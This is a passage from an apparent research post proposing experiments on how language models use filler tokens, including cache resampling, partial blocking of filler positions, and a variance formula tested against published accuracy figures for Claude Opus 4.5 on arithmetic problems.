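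In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek V3, different filler tokens may also pass through different experts. Repeating the same measurements on blocked filler would show how much of the variation between positions comes from the filler itself.

### Resampling from the cache

Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model might explore several candidate answers at the filler positions, and suggest testing this by resampling answers from the cached filler states. But with a fixed filler sequence, the cache is the same every time, so drawing eight answers from it only samples the same output probabilities eight times.

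In one proposed version, the model would write its own filler. For each problem, the experimenter would save eight caches with different filler and sample eight answers from each. If each filler sequence leads the model towards one candidate answer, answers from the same cache should agree much more often than answers from different caches. If the variety comes from the final sampling, the two rates of agreement should be about equal.

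To test whether one cache contains several candidate answers, an experimenter would let the model read a random half of the filler positions and replace the rest with blocked filler, then repeat this with 20 different halves and record the most probable answer each time. If different positions support different candidates, the answer should depend on which half the model can read, and a candidate should become less likely whenever the positions that support it are replaced.

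Changing the cache could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to candidates. As a control, the experimenter would apply the same replacements to problems the model already solves without filler. Frequent changes in its answers to those problems would suggest disruption.

### Errors and the averaging formula

The same method could test whether the model averages noisy estimates. The experimenter would let the model read one block of filler at a time and record the error in its numerical answer. These errors give the variance of a single estimate, s², and the correlation between errors from different blocks, r. If the model averages its estimates, the variance when it reads k blocks should be s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

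Suppose the errors from each of eight blocks have a standard deviation of 6 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Their average should have a variance of 36 × (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 20.25, and so a standard deviation of 4.5. If the model's errors with all eight blocks have a standard deviation of about 4.5, averaging is a good explanation. If the standard deviation is 1, the blocks must be contributing different information.

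The model can still use the question in every run, so the blocks will share some errors for that reason alone. The experimenter should therefore also record the answer with all eight blocks replaced. The formula leaves out bias, which averaging can't remove.

*Reading Between the Dots* provides some evidence of small numerical errors inside a model. When its decoding pipeline missed the right number, it often returned either a number that was off by one or a different number from the same calculation. Averaging across positions could correct the off-by-one errors if some were too high and others too low.

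We can also roughly compare the formula with published accuracy figures. The table uses Claude Opus 4.5's results on the generated arithmetic problems from *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Assuming each copy of the problem gives one estimate, we can calculate how much of the fall in variance between one and ten copies should occur at each stage. The correlation cancels out.

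| Copies of the problem | Accuracy (%) | Share of accuracy gain (%) | Predicted share of fall in variance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 63 | 56 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 87 | 74 |
| 5 | 59.9 | 96 | 89 |
| 10 | 60.4 | 100 | 100 |

The two curves have similar shapes, although accuracy rises faster. Accuracy doesn't have to rise in proportion to the fall in variance, and re-reading would also produce a large gain from the second copy, so we can't identify the cause from the curve's shape without measuring the separate errors.

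Independent heuristics could make the combined error much smaller than the averaging formula predicts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku got the exact sum of 36 and 59 by combining the sum's approximate size with its last digit. Dividing a computation into parts could also make the error smaller than predicted, since the answer may become exact once all the parts are available.

Independent heuristics and a divided computation should be easiest to tell apart on problems that the model rarely solves without filler. If the heuristics are independent, any one block should make the right answer somewhat more likely, because each heuristic rules out some wrong answers. If the computation is divided, a block that supplies only tungsten's atomic number doesn't make any particular sum more likely unless the model can also recall carbon's.
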